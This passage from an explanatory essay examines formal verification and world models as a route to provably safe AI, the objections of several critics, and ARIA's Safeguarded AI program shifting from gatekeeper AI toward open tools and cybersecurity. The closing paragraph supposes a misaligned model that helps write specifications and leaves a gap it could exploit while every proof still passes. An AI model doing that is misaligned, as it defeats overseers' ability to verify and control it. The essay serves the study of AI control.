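Tegmark and Omohundro themselves raise another worry, about timing. An AI may need to be about as generally intelligent as a person before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network and extract the algorithms. That depends on interpretability, which Carina Hong hoped Axiom's approach could partly do without.

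### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Checking an AI's decisions, as in the reservoir example, avoids both problems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an uninterpretable AI as long as the verifier can establish that its actions are safe. They also argue that a system can have a clear specification even when its parts don't. For example, an engineer can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian without defining how a camera should recognize a pedestrian.

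Hatfield-Dodds objects that this has "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. His example is the DNA synthesizer that requires a proof that its product is safe for humans. He says such a proof would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

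In the 2024 paper, Tegmark, Omohundro and their co-authors ask for something easier, a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That seems feasible, because the machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. But it would protect people much less, since someone could design a virus that isn't on the list.

Other critics doubt that any mathematical model could be good enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that provably safe general AI isn't feasible and notes that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to the point about physics, which is that current theories are reliable in the conditions where AI operates, and a specification can forbid the system from leaving those conditions.

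Andrew Dickson raises a more serious objection in his 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. Even with the right laws of physics, people often lack the measurements needed to predict what a real system will do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so the world model has to include estimates from data and represent its own uncertainty.

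That uncertainty adds up quickly. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof of perfect safety over n steps means the system is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, that lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. An AI that acts thousands of times a day would need a far more reliable model for the proof to provide much assurance.

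People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests describing a set of things each person might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever of them the person does. This could work for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian can move only so fast. But if an AI talks to people, the set has to include whatever it might persuade them to do, and it may then be possible to prove very little about the system's safety.

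The best reply to this criticism is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. In the reservoir example, an engineer can see which number to question. Hatfield-Dodds could accept this and still say that engineers would find the important assumptions sooner through threat modeling, at least when they don't already have a good formal model.

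They also reply that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to build accurate models of it. This reply is less convincing, because an AI might succeed by understanding one weakness very well, whereas a safety proof has to cover every weakness.

Advocates disagree about how far to take formal verification. Dougherty prefers to use it as one layer of defense among several. Omohundro told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the world gap than fully embrace that approach.

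### ARIA's change of plan

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice, Safeguarded AI, has also changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the £59 million program, whose first director was David Dalrymple. ARIA (2025) described the original aim as showing how to build "gatekeeper" AI that uses world models and proofs to find and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

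ARIA planned to give £18 million of this to a single specialist AI nonprofit with safety as its main purpose, which would have developed the machine learning. ARIA required strong governance and security standards, and offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals.

ARIA called off the award in 2025, shortly before the full proposals were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". By the time ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

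Dougherty agreed that general models would probably acquire these skills as a side effect of other progress. He was surprised only that Dalrymple's team hadn't expected this from the start. He had also heard of at least one promising venture that began with this grant in mind and wasn't giving up.

Events since then mostly support the decision. Ammann (2026) reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the organization behind Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The Anthropic project on 123 libraries also relied on a general model, although Theorem's staff helped to run the project. Specialists' expertise may therefore stay valuable even where their models lose their value.

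ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools that any AI can use. They include languages for writing world models and specifications, a database where many agents can work on proofs at once, and ways for people to audit the results. Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will use the tools to train their models, since a proof has to cover every case and is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

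ARIA had planned to try the gatekeeper on applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, but it dropped the main funding round for that work and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further rolling call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break what they build.

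Theorem, one of the specialist companies, has a small part in this. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 grants of up to £500,000 each, including one to Theorem's Jason Gross for a project called SFBench. This grant is one of the few direct signs of what supporters of guaranteed safe AI think of the companies.

ARIA gives another reason for the change, which matters more for the idea of proving AI safe. The gatekeeper was meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than putting a general chatbot online. That plan made sense only if developers might otherwise hold back the riskiest systems, a hope ARIA now considers "falsified". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The program still develops tools for world models, but its main applications now protect the world from AI instead of proving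 that a powerful AI is safe.

ARIA's decision weakens the argument that safety research needs specialist provers to make proofs easy enough to produce. ARIA had a strong reason to want such a prover and had set aside money for one, but it concluded that general models would be good enough. It also gave up influence over the developer, because it can't set governance and security standards for frontier companies as it could for an organization it funded.

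The decision doesn't refute the argument that an agent trained only to prove theorems would be less dangerous than a general model. But the agent would reduce danger only if people used it instead of general models, and ARIA expects general models to be widely available anyway.

The specialist's advantage could return if general models became too untrustworthy to help with verification. Ammann treats this as an open question and is watching whether frontier models stay reasonably steerable through 2030. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, people's trust has to rest on the specifications and assumptions. A misaligned model that helped write those could leave a gap it could exploit, and the kernel would still accept every proof. A prover limited to mathematics would be less likely to do this, but it would also be little help in writing specifications for hospitals or power grids.
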